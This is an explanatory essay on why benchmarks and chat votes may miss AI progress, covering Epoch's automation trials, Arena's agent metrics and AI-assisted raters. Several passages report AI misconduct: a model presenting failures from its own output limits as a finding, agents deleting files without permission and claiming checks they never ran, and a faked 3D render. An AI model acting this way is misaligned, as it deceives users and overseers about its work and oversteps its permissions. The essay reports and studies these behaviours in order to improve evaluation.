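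A model can beat a professional's work on a GDPval task and still be unable to do the job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* called GDPval the most plausible early indicator of job automation, but argued that it had the same problem as other benchmarks, with models passing the human mark soon after its release. For that piece, researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his own work to AI in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

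### Would an employer accept the work?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, then built a larger test from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each received eleven tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one unaided attempt at each task.

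Epoch graded the models' work against the criteria it uses for its staff. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65 per cent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier criteria. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

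In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A voter who read only the summary could miss this error and might well prefer the report to a more cautious one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempts.

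Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 had the same score on Arena's text leaderboard in late November, but Fable 5.2's average at Epoch was 17 points higher than its predecessor's had been a month earlier. This is some evidence, though not strong, of an improvement that did not show up in chat votes. With only a few tasks and one attempt at each, luck could have affected the averages a lot, and the two rounds may not have been equally difficult. The improvement may also be in something other than chat, in which case chat votes would not be expected to reflect it.

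A staff standard also has a ceiling. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Once a chart was acceptable, improving it could not have raised the score. The criteria also reflect what one organisation wants, so a model earns no credit for merits that its staff did not think to list.

### What happens afterwards

Some faults appear only when someone acts on an answer. Research TASTE could not test for these because nobody carried out its proposals, but an earlier project did test for them. In 2024, Si, Yang and Hashimoto asked more than 100 language-processing researchers to write or review research ideas, and the reviewers judged AI's ideas more novel than those of human experts.

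In a follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas from AI or from experts to 43 researchers. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out an idea and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other researchers then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. Scores for AI's ideas fell significantly more than those for human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. This erased the lead that AI had held before the ideas were carried out, and human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

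The first reviewers were specialists, but even they could not reliably predict how the ideas would turn out. However, the study compared AI with people, not an old model with a new one, and it found that raters had been too generous to AI. To reveal a hidden ceiling, a researcher would need ideas from two generations of models that reviewers rated equally before the ideas were carried out. If the newer model's ideas then led to better results, the first ratings had missed the improvement.

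Random assignment stops the better researchers from choosing the more attractive ideas, but with 43 projects, chance can still give one group more capable researchers. The final judgments were also reviewers' opinions, although the reviewers could now see results. And when a test takes more than 100 hours per idea, companies may have replaced the models by the time it is finished. Outcomes are easier to measure for everyday work. A developer could record whether people sent a drafted letter without rewriting it, or whether a program was still in use a month later.

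### What people do while they work

Arena began to measure such behaviour in June 2026 with a leaderboard for agents. People set a task, such as building a website, and work with a single agent, sometimes over hundreds of turns. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 of these tasks in one week. There is no rival answer to vote against. Instead, the site picks the agent's main model at random and records what happens, so that

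score of a model = average outcome with that model − average outcome across all models

Because the choice of model is random, people with difficult tasks are as likely to get one model as another. A small exception is that the site may switch models partway through a session that is about to fail, to keep it running.

According to Arena's *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* (2026), the overall score gives equal weight to four signals. Task completion records whether people confirm the job is done, and praise versus complaint compares their positive and negative remarks. Steerability measures how often they have to correct the model and whether the correction works. Bash reliability measures how often the model makes mistakes on the command line. If two models tied in votes but people had to correct one half as often as the other on similar tasks, the votes would not show this practical difference.

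The steerability signal also failed to account for how many mistakes a model made. Until 30 September 2026, it measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. Suppose one agent makes 40 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 30 of them when corrected, while another makes 4 and fixes 2. The first would have scored 75 per cent and the second 50 per cent, although the second left its user with 2 unsolved problems instead of 10.

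Arena acknowledged that the newest models needed fewer corrections and that the old score gave them no credit for it. A model that improved by avoiding easy mistakes could even have scored lower, because its remaining mistakes would be the hard ones to fix. The revised score covers every turn that can be judged and penalises repeated corrections more than a single one that works immediately. Two weeks later, Arena corrected the same flaw in the command-line signal, which had covered only sessions where something went wrong.

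The revised scores are still relative to the average model. If every model needed five fewer corrections per 100 turns, no score would change. Adding a strong model can also lower the scores of models whose behavior hasn't changed. Measuring whether agents in general are improving would require the raw number of corrections, preferably on tasks of similar difficulty.

People's reactions also depend on what they notice. Arena's *Arena Alignment Index* (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and found that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't. Someone who believes such a claim may confirm that the task is complete, which raises the model's score. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on twelve agents that operate a computer. Correctness influenced the votes most, but people also favoured agents that interacted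 with them and corrected themselves, even when those agents completed about as much of the task as others.

### Giving raters an assistant

Another check is to randomly divide raters into two groups, show both the same pairs of answers, and give one group an AI's critique of each answer. If a new model's lead over the old one is much larger in the assisted group, the unassisted raters may have been missing real differences.

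AI critiques can help people find flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people identified about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Writers had planted some of those flaws to make the summaries misleading. The model that McAleese and colleagues trained to criticise code caught about 85 per cent of the planted bugs, while the reviewers caught about a quarter. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, which is direct evidence of faults above the raters' ceiling.

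The critic also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. A larger lead for the new model among assisted raters could therefore come from errors the assistant wrongly reports in the old model's answers, or from an assistant that favors the new model's style. Planted pairs can test for this if some of them contain two sound answers. If the assistant regularly persuades people to reject one of those answers, it is leading them to see differences that aren't there.

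An assistant that has the same blind spot as the model it checks is a harder problem. If both accept a nonsensical question, the critique will not mention the problem, and the assisted votes will look just like the unassisted ones. The Center for AI Safety describes a case in which GPT-5.5 delivered a fake 3D render. Detecting it required opening the 3D project and inspecting the geometry, which an AI judge that could not reliably use the software would not do.

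Suppose raters alone notice 30 per cent of serious faults. An assistant that independently flags 60 per cent of them could raise the figure to 1 − 0.7 × 0.4, or 72 per cent. If the assistant has learned the same mistakes as the answering model and flags only 10 per cent, the figure rises to 37 per cent. A researcher who assumed the assistant was competent would wrongly conclude from this small rise that few serious faults were left to find.

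Using another company's model as the judge should help, at least by reducing favouritism. Arena's *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70 per cent more often than people do, and Hong reports that models preferred their own output to better human work. However, companies train on much of the same text, and their models can share errors.

### Two checks on a lead of 3 points

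None of these checks can identify a ceiling with certainty, but two together can often show whether raters are missing improvements or progress is slow. Suppose a new model wins 50.5 per cent of 10,000 decisive votes against its predecessor, a lead of about 3 Arena points, and the developer wants to know whether it makes fewer serious errors.

Let f(old) and f(new) be the shares of answers that contain a serious error, and h the share of such errors that raters notice. If nothing else affects the votes, the new model's win rate is

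0.5 + h × [ f(old) − f(new) ] / 2

Very different situations can lead to the same small lead.

| Errors that raters notice | Answers with a serious error, old model | Answers with a serious error, new model | Expected lead in Arena points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 10% | 31 |
| 10% | 20% | 10% | 3 |
| 90% | 20% | 19% | 3 |
| 10% | 20% | 19% | Less than 1 |

The developer first plants errors like those the old model makes. Suppose raters notice 90 per cent of them. With 10,000 votes, the win rate is uncertain by about 1 percentage point either way. Under the formula, that range corresponds to anything from a 1-point rise in serious errors to a 3-point fall. If the planted errors are a fair sample, the raters would have seen a large improvement, so progress on these errors really has been slow.

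If raters notice only 10 per cent of errors, the same votes are compatible with errors becoming 10 points more common or disappearing altogether. The developer then needs a second check, and pays specialists to examine 400 answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. Suppose they find serious errors in 80 of the old model's answers and 40 of the new one's. The error rate has fallen by 10 points, with a 95 per cent range of about 5 to 15, so the new model is clearly more accurate even though the public votes could not show it. If the specialists had found errors in 80 and 76 answers instead, the developer would have no good evidence of an improvement, and would also know that the public votes could not have shown one.

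Suppose instead that raters notice 90 per cent of planted errors and the specialists find that errors have halved. The lead should then be about 31 points, so a lead of 3 means that the new model is losing votes for some other reason. The developer could rewrite some of the new model's answers in the old model's style, keep the content the same, and see whether the lead rises towards 31.
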